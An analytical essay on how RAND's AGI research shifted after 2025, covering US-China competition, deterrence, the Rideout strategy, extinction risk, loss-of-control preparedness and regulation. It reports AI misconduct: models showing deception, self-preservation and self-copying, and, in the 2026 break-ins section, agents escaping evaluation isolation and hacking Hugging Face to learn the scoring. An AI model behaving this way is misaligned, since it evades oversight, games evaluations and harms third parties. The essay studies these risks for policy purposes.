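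The political scientist James Fearon defended the argument about deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned. He doubted that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another, because the attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at the first attempt without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and keep other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon worried more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

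### What the two countries could do together

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, published on 4 August 2025, assessed what each problem on Mitre and Predd's list would lead the two governments to do. It found that wonder weapons would create incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation. A country with such a weapon might be tempted to use it, and a country without one might strike before its rival is ready, but both would lose from an accidental war. For systemic shifts and instability, it found incentives to compete and to cooperate.

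Only two problems gave the United States and China reason to cooperate and none to compete: non-experts making weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems acting on their own. Neither government can manage these dangers alone, and neither gains if the other fails. These dangers are also the closest to RAND's original concern with catastrophic risk, so its focus on rivalry produced a new argument for working with China on them.

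The RAND paper recommended deliberate diplomacy to build on a small precedent, the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The paper came out less than two weeks after an Action Plan that treated China mainly as an opponent, so it is hard to read as an attempt to follow the White House. American policy later moved in the same direction. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

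A shared interest may still not be enough to produce cooperation. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* explains why with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a reason to defect even though both would do better if they cooperated than if they both defected. Suppose, for illustration, each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other's AI programme and 1 point if both do. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each country then scores higher by sabotaging, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both sabotage and get 1 point each instead of 3.

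In the RAND model, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes the competition worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheats. These results depend on the payoffs the model assumes, and nobody knows the real ones. RAND's December 2025 newsletter described a study in which the two governments could also decide that the risks of racing outweigh the advantage of being first.

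In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe pointed to another obstacle. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors could check compliance with an arms control treaty only by looking into each country's military and commercial secrets. They proposed an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being excluded from valuable markets.

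### The AGI Rideout strategy

In April 2026 RAND published its most developed answer to the danger of a race, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI. They state that their strategy is not a plan for winning the race or restricting its pace.

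In a September podcast, RAND (2026) asked Mueller and Frelinger why they compared the race to shooting the rapids. Mueller said that a large part of going down a rapid is surviving it, and that nobody fully controls the boat. Governments have limited influence over how fast AI advances and can't see far ahead. Frelinger added that this rapid is unmapped, so a route that looks safe may have a serious hazard around the next boulder.

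The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its nuclear forces, which gave it a reason to fire quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s both had forces that could survive a first strike, so their leaders did not need to rush. Frelinger and Mueller want a similar change for AI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to damage and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They also propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a national intelligence centre for AI, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source.

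The argument has three premises: states that expect a decisive first-mover advantage will fear that a rival will develop AGI first, they may attack to prevent this, and they have less reason to attack a rival that is hard to damage.

### Does belief in a decisive lead breed fear?

RAND's own exercises offer some evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage encourages aggression. In the crisis game described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) in *Infinite Potential*, players who thought AGI gave such an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. The result is weak evidence about Chinese leaders, who may not share the belief. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Aggression driven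 by this belief is therefore mostly a future danger.

Supporters of a race think a lead would be real and valuable. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* calls AI the defining competition of the century and quotes the Action Plan's claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Mahmood (2026) argues in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that dominance in AI is itself national security, because the newest models can already find thousands of flaws in software that people thought was secure. If they are right, a country has good reason to fear coming second.

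RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations to examine when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. A leader can reinvest its higher earnings in infrastructure, or use wider deployment to collect data that improves its models. These effects widen the gap even if AI never improves itself, while imitation and construction delays narrow it.

Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on whether reinvestment widens it faster than imitation closes it. Suppose reinvestment widens the gap by 30 per cent a year. If imitation closes 40 per cent of it each year, the gap shrinks by a tenth annually and falls to about a third of its original size after ten years. If imitation closes only 20 per cent, the gap grows by a tenth annually and is more than two and a half times as large after ten years. The RAND simulations produced both patterns across a wide range of assumptions, but they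 don't show which one applies to the real world.

Several researchers expect that a lead in AGI would not be decisive. Mazarr thinks very advanced AI will come through many small steps and will improve some fields much sooner than others, so there will be no single moment when one country can take total control. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. These are sensible reasons for doubt, but they rest mostly on how earlier technologies spread, and an AI that speeds up its own development might not follow that pattern.

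The first premise holds whether or not a decisive lead is possible, because fear depends on what leaders believe. But if such a lead is possible, being second could also be a disaster, and a strategy for avoiding disasters has to account for that.

### Does fear lead to attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept this premise and base a policy on it. Under the policy, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, as the threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

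Mazarr and two RAND colleagues rejected MAIM because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argued that there is no clear point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too uncertain to justify starting a war. The threat of attack could even lead countries to develop AI faster, since a country that reached very powerful AI before being attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr thought MAIM reversed Cold War deterrence by keeping each side constantly ready to strike first, when peace had depended on neither side being able to gain from doing so.

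Preventive attacks may be so impractical that nobody would launch one. Mueller had co-written the article that judged a major war over AI unlikely, yet Rideout is largely a strategy for preventing one. The two positions are consistent if Rideout is insurance against an unlikely but ruinous event. It would also help against smaller attacks, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations. Mueller noted in his essay for the Perry World House volume that these may be hard to trace, so the threat of retaliation deters them less.

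The think tank CNAS wants American officials to rehearse a scenario in which they decide when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. RAND's simulations suggest that a country behind in the race gains much more by acting while the gap is small. The obvious response is to invest more, but a frightened government might see this finding as a reason for early sabotage.

The premise is therefore plausible for covert sabotage but weak for open war between nuclear powers. Committing to race doesn't remove the problem, because the closer one country seems to winning, the more the other has to gain by interfering.

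### Would resilience reduce the incentive?

Mueller's essay describes denial, threats of punishment and rewards for restraint as three ways to prevent attacks on a country's AI programme. Denial means reducing what an attack is likely to achieve, which a country can do by spreading the work over more sites, protecting them better and keeping backups. If an attack on its data centres had a 60 per cent chance of setting the programme back by two years, these measures might cut that chance to 15 per cent. The attacker would run the same risk of retaliation for much less benefit. Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes.

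The nuclear comparison is weakest when a lead in AI compounds. A missile that survives an attack keeps its deterrent value regardless of the other side's economy, but a country can protect every data centre it has and still fall further behind each month. *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes this objection and adds that Beijing might read American hardening as preparation to seize a monopoly. Resilience also takes years to build, so a rival that sees it is losing the chance to attack successfully might act before the work is finished.

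The second half of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, countering an adversary's new weapons, would help even if China reached a capability first. It would not help much against a rival whose AI produced new threats faster than the United States could counter them.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience could become an advantage over rivals, because a country that recovers quickly from failures can use AI more widely. It defines success as the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. This is RAND's answer to another possible objection from supporters of racing, that spare sites, security work and new agencies use money and engineers that might go into better models.

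Resilience makes the most sense if a lead in AI would be temporary, because a country then loses little by spending some effort on protection. If a lead would be quick and decisive, resilience still protects the leader's AI industry from sabotage but does little for the country in second place. Rideout is a good hedge while nobody knows which case is true, but it can't replace staying close to the leader. Mazarr accepts this and makes continued investment in AI one of the four parts of his strategy.

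### What the focus on rivalry changed

In an August 2026 interview with RAND, Matan Chorev, who now directs RAND Global and Emerging Risks, compared the present with RAND's early years after the Second World War, when nobody yet understood what nuclear weapons would mean for policy. He said the division's mission is to help decision-makers understand, anticipate and navigate another rapid transformation. He thought planning was harder this time, partly because governments do not control AI as they controlled nuclear weapons. He said failure to prepare could be catastrophic "not only for U.S. national security, but also for humanity itself".

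RAND's researchers still write about dangers to everyone, including terrorism and AI that people can't control. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that lets people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of life.

The focus on rivalry brought into RAND's research a danger that Alstott's 2023 testimony had not developed, that of a war starting because governments fear what AI will do for their enemies. It gave RAND a reason to study Chinese leaders' beliefs and apply the tools of nuclear strategy. It also led to some criticism of American ambitions. Chorev and his colleague Salman Ahmed found that both the United States and China would struggle to turn advantages in AI into dominance, because they depend on others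 for resources and markets. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* complains that most Washington think tanks have adopted a winner-takes-all view. This is a poor description of RAND's AGI research, since Rideout and the paper on cooperation both argue against that view.

It became harder to argue that the United States should hold back its own companies. Once the main question is how the United States compares with China, anyone who, like Alstott, wants to hold back an unsafe model has to show that China would not gain from the delay. Mitre raised this objection to a moratorium, and Frelinger and Mueller ruled out restricting the pace of progress as an aim. RAND mainly dropped the idea of restraint by the United States alone, and still studied verified limits on both countries, as Baker's team had done.

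By the four-part test, RAND reframed the theme. It added a new danger and a new source of danger (frightened governments), shifted its emphasis from oversight of developers to resilience, and addressed defence planners more directly. The new administration can't have caused this change, because RAND had started the programme in December 2023 and Mitre and Predd's paper appeared only weeks after Trump took office. But it may explain why later papers presented resilience as a way to compete.

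In RAND's 2025 volume, the most direct criticism of the AI race came from Miles Brundage, an outside contributor. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027 and argued that competition was already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. He called for baseline standards, with verification and incentives to comply.

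## Loss of control and human extinction

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Miles Brundage has warned of this danger, saying that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. Few federal agencies had reason to pay RAND to study loss of control. If RAND's research simply followed the government's interests, this theme should have faded after January 2025. The AI Action Plan did not mention deceptive models, which had worried Biden's drafters. In September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

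RAND nevertheless published at least four studies on the subject in 2025. They covered human extinction, emergency planning, a crisis game about a robot insurgency and, in November, ways the world might respond to an AI that acts outside human control.

### RAND's position in 2024

Loss of control did not dominate RAND's discussion of AI catastrophe before the change of administration. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), RAND's record of a panel of five experts, Benjamin Boudreaux described a slow catastrophe in which AI wears down the institutions people need, and said his own worry didn't require AGI. Jonathan Welburn's worst case was a collapse resulting from concentrated wealth and power. Alstott worried that someone might use AI to bring back smallpox.

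Two publications from that year treated loss of control more directly. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in Science that RAND lists among its research, warned of an irreversible loss of human control and argued for governing AI before that happened. The other, RAND's (2024) assessment of global catastrophic risks, put AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The Department of Homeland Security sponsored the assessment to inform the work of FEMA, the federal disaster-response agency.

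FEMA's main job is to deal with disasters, and it has no power over how companies train AI models. So RAND was already using federal money to study readiness for an AI catastrophe before the election. Researchers elsewhere were studying readiness too. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (July 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, and loss of control was the first of its three scenarios.

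### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a project on whether AI could cause human extinction. He carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician, and RAND published the result, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in the spring of 2025. He explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count as extinction. They examined three threats that people often consider existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

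Nuclear weapons did not meet the standard. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, and launching all of them would be a cataclysm, but people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. Even if they were detonated over the areas with the most to burn, the weapons would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

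Disease came closer to being an extinction threat, but the researchers thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave about 800,000, which is far too many for extinction. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill all but one person in about 2.7 million. The researchers judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

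Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. However, factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their production without international monitors stopping it. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, the researchers thought this kind of geoengineering might disprove their hypothesis.

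In any of these scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed

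The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four capabilities would fail to cause human extinction. Vermeer wrote that extinction would be very hard to cause and could not happen by accident, but he also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

His remedies mostly concern the means of destruction. He recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also protect people from other people. He supported AI safety research because it would reduce lesser but more certain harms. He opposed shutting down AI development.

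### Where the extinction study falls short

Vermeer's method has an advantage over asking experts for the probability of extinction, because its claims, such as how many people a given pathogen would leave alive, can be checked. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has given 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as calling all such estimates wild guesses.

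The study examined only three methods by which AI could cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies and publicises such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to these. People can't list everything that a system much cleverer than them might think of. The study therefore shows that certain routes to extinction are difficult, but gives much less evidence about whether others are easy.

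The Observatory's more important objection was that an AI could take control without first killing nearly everyone. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once in power, an AI could kill the remaining people by any method, over any length of time, and might get some of them to do the killing.

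The comparison is imperfect because Germany had an army to occupy the country, while an AI would need a substitute, such as robots or human collaborators. Vermeer's team included both physical control and persuasion among its four requirements. But the Observatory is right that the team set a very demanding standard. If people permanently lost control of their future, that would be a catastrophe even if nobody died, and the study was not designed to assess that possibility.

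Vermeer's case against a shutdown also has a gap. He argued that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". Whether he is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and his team had been sceptical of estimates of that likelihood. He also treated a shutdown as giving up the benefits permanently, but someone who wants a long delay is proposing to postpone them.

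This rejection of a shutdown is unlikely to have been an adjustment to the new administration, because a formal report published in spring 2025 probably reflects work done mostly in 2024. RAND has also kept studying how to assess such risks. In June 2026 a group that included one of the extinction researchers published *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

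### Plans for an emergency

On 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The study reported that researchers had already seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. It also found that governments and developers had not agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

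Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has copied itself onto servers elsewhere. Without an agreed definition or threshold for such incidents, its engineers may treat this as an ordinary software fault or spend days arguing about whether to tell anyone. Under the study's proposals, they would have criteria for recognising the problem and a rehearsed procedure for escalating it within the company, which would already have fast and flexible ways to contain the model. Governments would consider requiring companies to report such incidents and would track computing resources, which might help find the copy.

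Containment, the last step, is the least certain. Somani and colleagues warned that firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Detection is also uncertain because it relies heavily on tests before release, and a model may behave differently in a test than after release.

The study also recommends preventive measures. It calls for developers and public AI safety institutes to prioritise alignment (making a system's aims match what people intend) and build validated safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Its proposals for mandatory reporting and compute tracking resemble parts of Biden's revoked order. But the study addressed governments in general,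 so it is weaker evidence of what RAND was prepared to recommend to the US government.

### Rehearsing "the day after"

RAND studies preparation mainly through a two-hour crisis game called "Day After AGI", which it runs on a platform named Infinite Potential. The players are policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Former federal officials join them in some games, including those covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*.

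The organisers give the players a plausible future in which AGI has advanced faster than governance and a crisis has begun. In the version in RAND's report on the robot insurgency game, the players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. They must recommend what the US government should do immediately and in the longer term. The researchers then collect the players' views on the main issues, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the playbooks (plans written in advance) they would have needed.

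Rich Girven, who works on the games at RAND, reported that he and his colleagues had run 52 games in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out at 13 or 14 people per game. According to *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's page about the group that runs the games, the total is now in the hundreds.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that players in the robot insurgency game prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis. Rapid analysis would help officials work out what was attacking them, while resilient infrastructure would keep essential services running. Vermeer co-wrote the report with Boudreaux, who had worried about slower harms in 2024.

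A larger study drew on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. According to RAND, each game followed one of five scenarios. Two concerned energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were titled Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. As the names suggest, the study treated loss of technical control as part of a wider breakdown that could also affect the economy and the legitimacy of institutions. It describes the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought essential to getting through such a breakdown. RAND intended the findings for governments, companies and civil society, and funded the work from its own income and donations.

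*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) also reported on 26 games, but they were about profound economic disruption caused by AI.

### What a game can reveal

A game is good at exposing gaps in a plan. If several groups of experienced officials can't agree on who has the authority to act, the real government may have the same difficulty. Playing may also be useful in itself, because an official who has spent two hours on a simulated AI crisis is less likely to first encounter the problem in a real one.

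Games can't show how likely a crisis is or how a real AI would behave, because their designers decide both. The samples are also small, with 26 games spread over five scenarios, or about five each, and people who accept an invitation to play may already take the danger seriously. Players' advice can also depend on their assumptions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which covers another RAND game, found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

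The format also favours answers about crisis response, because the games begin when control is already failing and it is too late for the players to stop the company from training the model. People in that position will naturally ask for better information and a response plan. Their answers are useful for designing the plan, but they can't show that planning for a crisis is a better use of effort than preventing one.

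### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, real events came closer to the scenarios. The L.A. Times reported that a swarm of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI had hacked another company while trying to solve a problem. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in an August investigation that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. They seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Axios wrote that there were other recent examples of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

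The attack bears out part of what Somani and colleagues had warned about a year earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. The agents were being tested at the time, so the harm occurred during the step meant to reveal danger before release.

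The attack is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI contained them. The International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, said in 2026 that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

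RAND's work on loss of control was not a response to these incidents. The emergency study came out a year before the Hugging Face attack, and the 26 games ended five months before it. Nevo mentioned the attack in his July interview, but as evidence of what models could do in cybersecurity. In September, RAND interviewed Frelinger and Mueller about avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, but about a strategy they had published in April.

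### Prevention without the federal government

In October 2026 Talking Points Memo, a US political news site, discussed a recent RAND report on existential risk and coexistence with AI, without giving its title. The writer found many of the report's assumptions hard to follow but thought its advice sensible, though difficult to carry out. The report recommended a safety-first regime, in which people make sure a new system does not endanger them before they build it or make it widely available. It also recommended that accountable public institutions take part in those decisions.

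The March 2026 paper by Predd and colleagues is the closest match to the news site's description among RAND's known publications. It also concerns coexistence between people and AI, and its stated goal is to turn a polarised debate into concrete strategies. The description is too general to establish that this is the same report. If the description is accurate, RAND published advice in 2026 that went further than Biden's order, which gave nobody the power to hold back an unsafe model.

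Other RAND work on prevention gave the federal government a smaller role. Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 experts to assess legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes, and suggested that decision-makers might do well to focus on promising measures that don't need federal involvement. They thought disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers could fix some problems in the near term. Alstott had also recommended a safe harbour in 2023, but alongside binding federal requirements.

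RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* assigns much of the preventive work to companies. It suggests that frontier developers, cloud providers and businesses using AI for high-risk purposes could set up separate risk teams and formal channels for raising concerns, and document safety cases. Smaller businesses could start by making a named executive responsible, listing their uses of AI and setting procedures for a person to override the AI. The report draws on interviews, games and published research, and describes these steps as feasible "under existing conditions".

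So the remedy moved towards preparation, but RAND did not give up prevention. In its work for American readers, the larger change was in who was responsible for prevention. In 2023 Alstott wanted the government to require safety measures and outside assessors to check them. By 2026 RAND was mostly asking companies to adopt such measures themselves, and the government to learn to recognise a crisis and respond to it. The danger and its source stayed the same but the remedy and the readers changed, so this theme counts as reframed under the four-part test.

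The new administration probably explains part of this. When the federal government opposes regulation, researchers who want results have good reason to look for measures that don't need federal action. The new administration explains the interest in preparation less well, since RAND had already assessed AI catastrophe for FEMA in 2024. Still, preparation suited the new politics. In November, CNAS (2025) argued that the administration's preference for innovation over restrictive rules did not remove the need to prepare for dangers, including loss of control, and that uncertainty about these dangers made awareness and a fast response necessary.

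### Is preparation enough?

A security institute like RAND knows how to prepare for emergencies. RAND doesn't build frontier models, but it has long experience with crisis games and access to the officials who would have to manage an emergency. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre said he worried that AGI would arrive before the US government was ready. Officials can agree with him without deciding whether AGI is near or whether extinction is a realistic danger. A response plan would also help if the dangerous system came from a foreign company beyond the reach of American rules.

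Other researchers have given the subject less attention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that the literature focuses almost entirely on alignment and prevention. He divided catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. He argued that society has to invest in resilience immediately for the impossible cases, to limit what an AI could attack.

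*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar distinction between three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm, but not enough for the US government to treat it as a national event. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. An emergency plan is most valuable for bounded cases. In a strict case, it might help only if officials acted before the loss became permanent.

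This is why some critics think preparation doesn't address the real problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would itself cause an unprecedented catastrophe. If so, a government that rehearses its response while companies keep building is preparing for an event it can't survive. Preparation might even do harm by making leaders feel safe enough to continue.

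*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposed that humanity delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Such a delay needs agreement between governments that distrust one another, and CBS News reported that China's government has rejected calls to slow down.

The disagreement depends largely on whether smaller failures will come before serious ones. If they do, governments can learn from each and tighten their rules, so preparing for failures also helps prevent worse ones. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, since it was alarming, limited and visible, but it was visible partly because the agents weren't good enough at hiding. A more capable system might give no warning, and then only measures taken before its release would help.

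RAND would not necessarily lose its audience by saying more about those measures. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The result should be read with some caution, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI dangers, supported the survey. RAND already has technical research that a delay would depend on. Larsen and colleagues' plan includes ways to verify compliance and deal with secret AI projects, which were central problems in Baker's 2025 study of international agreements.

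## Regulation, fairness and social harm

The AI Action Plan called for removing restrictions on AI companies and references to equity in federal guidance on AI risk. Measures that take effect before a model's release mostly restrict the company building it. If RAND adjusted its research to suit the new administration, the change should be easiest to see in its work on regulation and fairness.

### Five researchers on one panel

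The five researchers on RAND's March 2024 panel disagreed about whether AI posed an existential risk. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott said yes, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra said no, and Edward Geist, a nuclear strategist, wasn't sure. Alstott feared a return of smallpox and AI systems eventually running amok, while Boudreaux defined an existential risk as an unrecoverable harm to humanity's potential, which could mean extinction but also a life without meaningful activity or contact with other people.

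Boudreaux thought this harm had already begun. He cited social media's effects on mental well-being, declining trust in elections, bias and inequality, and the damage AI had done to journalism. Welburn imagined the owners of capital holding all the new technology, wealth and decision-making power. He expected this to hurt several generations but not to last forever. Kalra was less afraid of AI than of the problems it would worsen, such as income inequality and racial hatred.

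Alstott told the audience that none of these risks was necessarily more important than the others. But a panel can show what researchers worry about without showing what RAND pays them to study. RAND presented the event as evidence of its range of disciplines, so social harm probably took up a larger share of the conversation than of RAND's frontier AI research.

### Mandatory duties for developers

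RAND's position on binding rules was much clearer in 2023, and it became firmer during the year. In March, Jason Matheny's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) only advised senators to consider a regulatory framework that weighed security, civil liberties and competitiveness. In June, his *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked the House science committee to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. His suggested thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁶ operations and 100 billion parameters. The 10²⁶ figure was in this testimony three months before Alstott used it and four months before it appeared in Biden's order.

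In September, Alstott went further and compared the independent assessment he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. A company that needs approval before a launch in effect needs a licence, although Alstott didn't use that word.

Like Alstott, Matheny argued that oversight would help American companies compete. He said that government safety standards had helped the early aviation, car and drug industries win customers' trust. He also warned that a major accident could make the United States lose its lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. The new administration also wanted American companies to compete, but it rejected oversight as a way to help them.

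RAND's later work expresses more doubt that such rules can pass. Romanosky and colleagues asked their 24 experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure in a Delphi study, in which people answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts were not very hopeful about any of the measures. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last.

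These are the experts' ratings, not RAND's, and they don't show that mandatory audits would work badly. The experts judged both desirability and feasibility, and a good law that can't pass will rate poorly on feasibility. They took part in January and February 2025, just as Trump was revoking Biden's order, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. But they also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years, which is longer than a presidential term, so their pessimism can't have been only about Trump.

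The study's advice to look for measures that don't need the federal government is practical, but it would be a problem if every institute followed it. A serious accident could suddenly make Congress willing to act, and someone would need to have worked out a good law beforehand. RAND's 2025 study of security requirements did some of this work by describing a regime the government would enforce.

RAND kept analysing binding duties but mostly stopped recommending them to the US government, so the theme counts as faded under the four-part test. The main exception is the 2025 study on loss of control, which advised governments in general to consider requiring incident reports.

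### Courts and state legislatures

Courts can put pressure on AI developers without a new federal law or agency. Tort law lets people sue a company that harms them, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful in advance. In 2024, RAND Global and Emerging Risks published a report on what this means for developers whose models cause large-scale harm or are used by others to cause it. A second 2024 report, *Liability for harms from AI systems*, also examined how US tort law applies to AI.

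*Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later came from another part of RAND, the Justice Policy Program in its social policy division. It summarises a discussion in which participants proposed six tools: proactive governance, sector-specific rules, sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), safe harbours, courts, and shared responsibility. This was probably the discussion RAND had announced under the same title for October 2024. If so, the summary shows that RAND was still willing to publish on liability in September 2025, but not that it had started new work.

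State legislatures can also regulate AI without Washington, and the federal government has been trying to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Trump demanded a single federal standard that November and signed an executive order on the matter a month later. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would create a national framework. Lawyers call this pre-emption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

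RAND does not seem to have published a full study of pre-emption, but the think tank CSIS has. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and with companies' own policies, and finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

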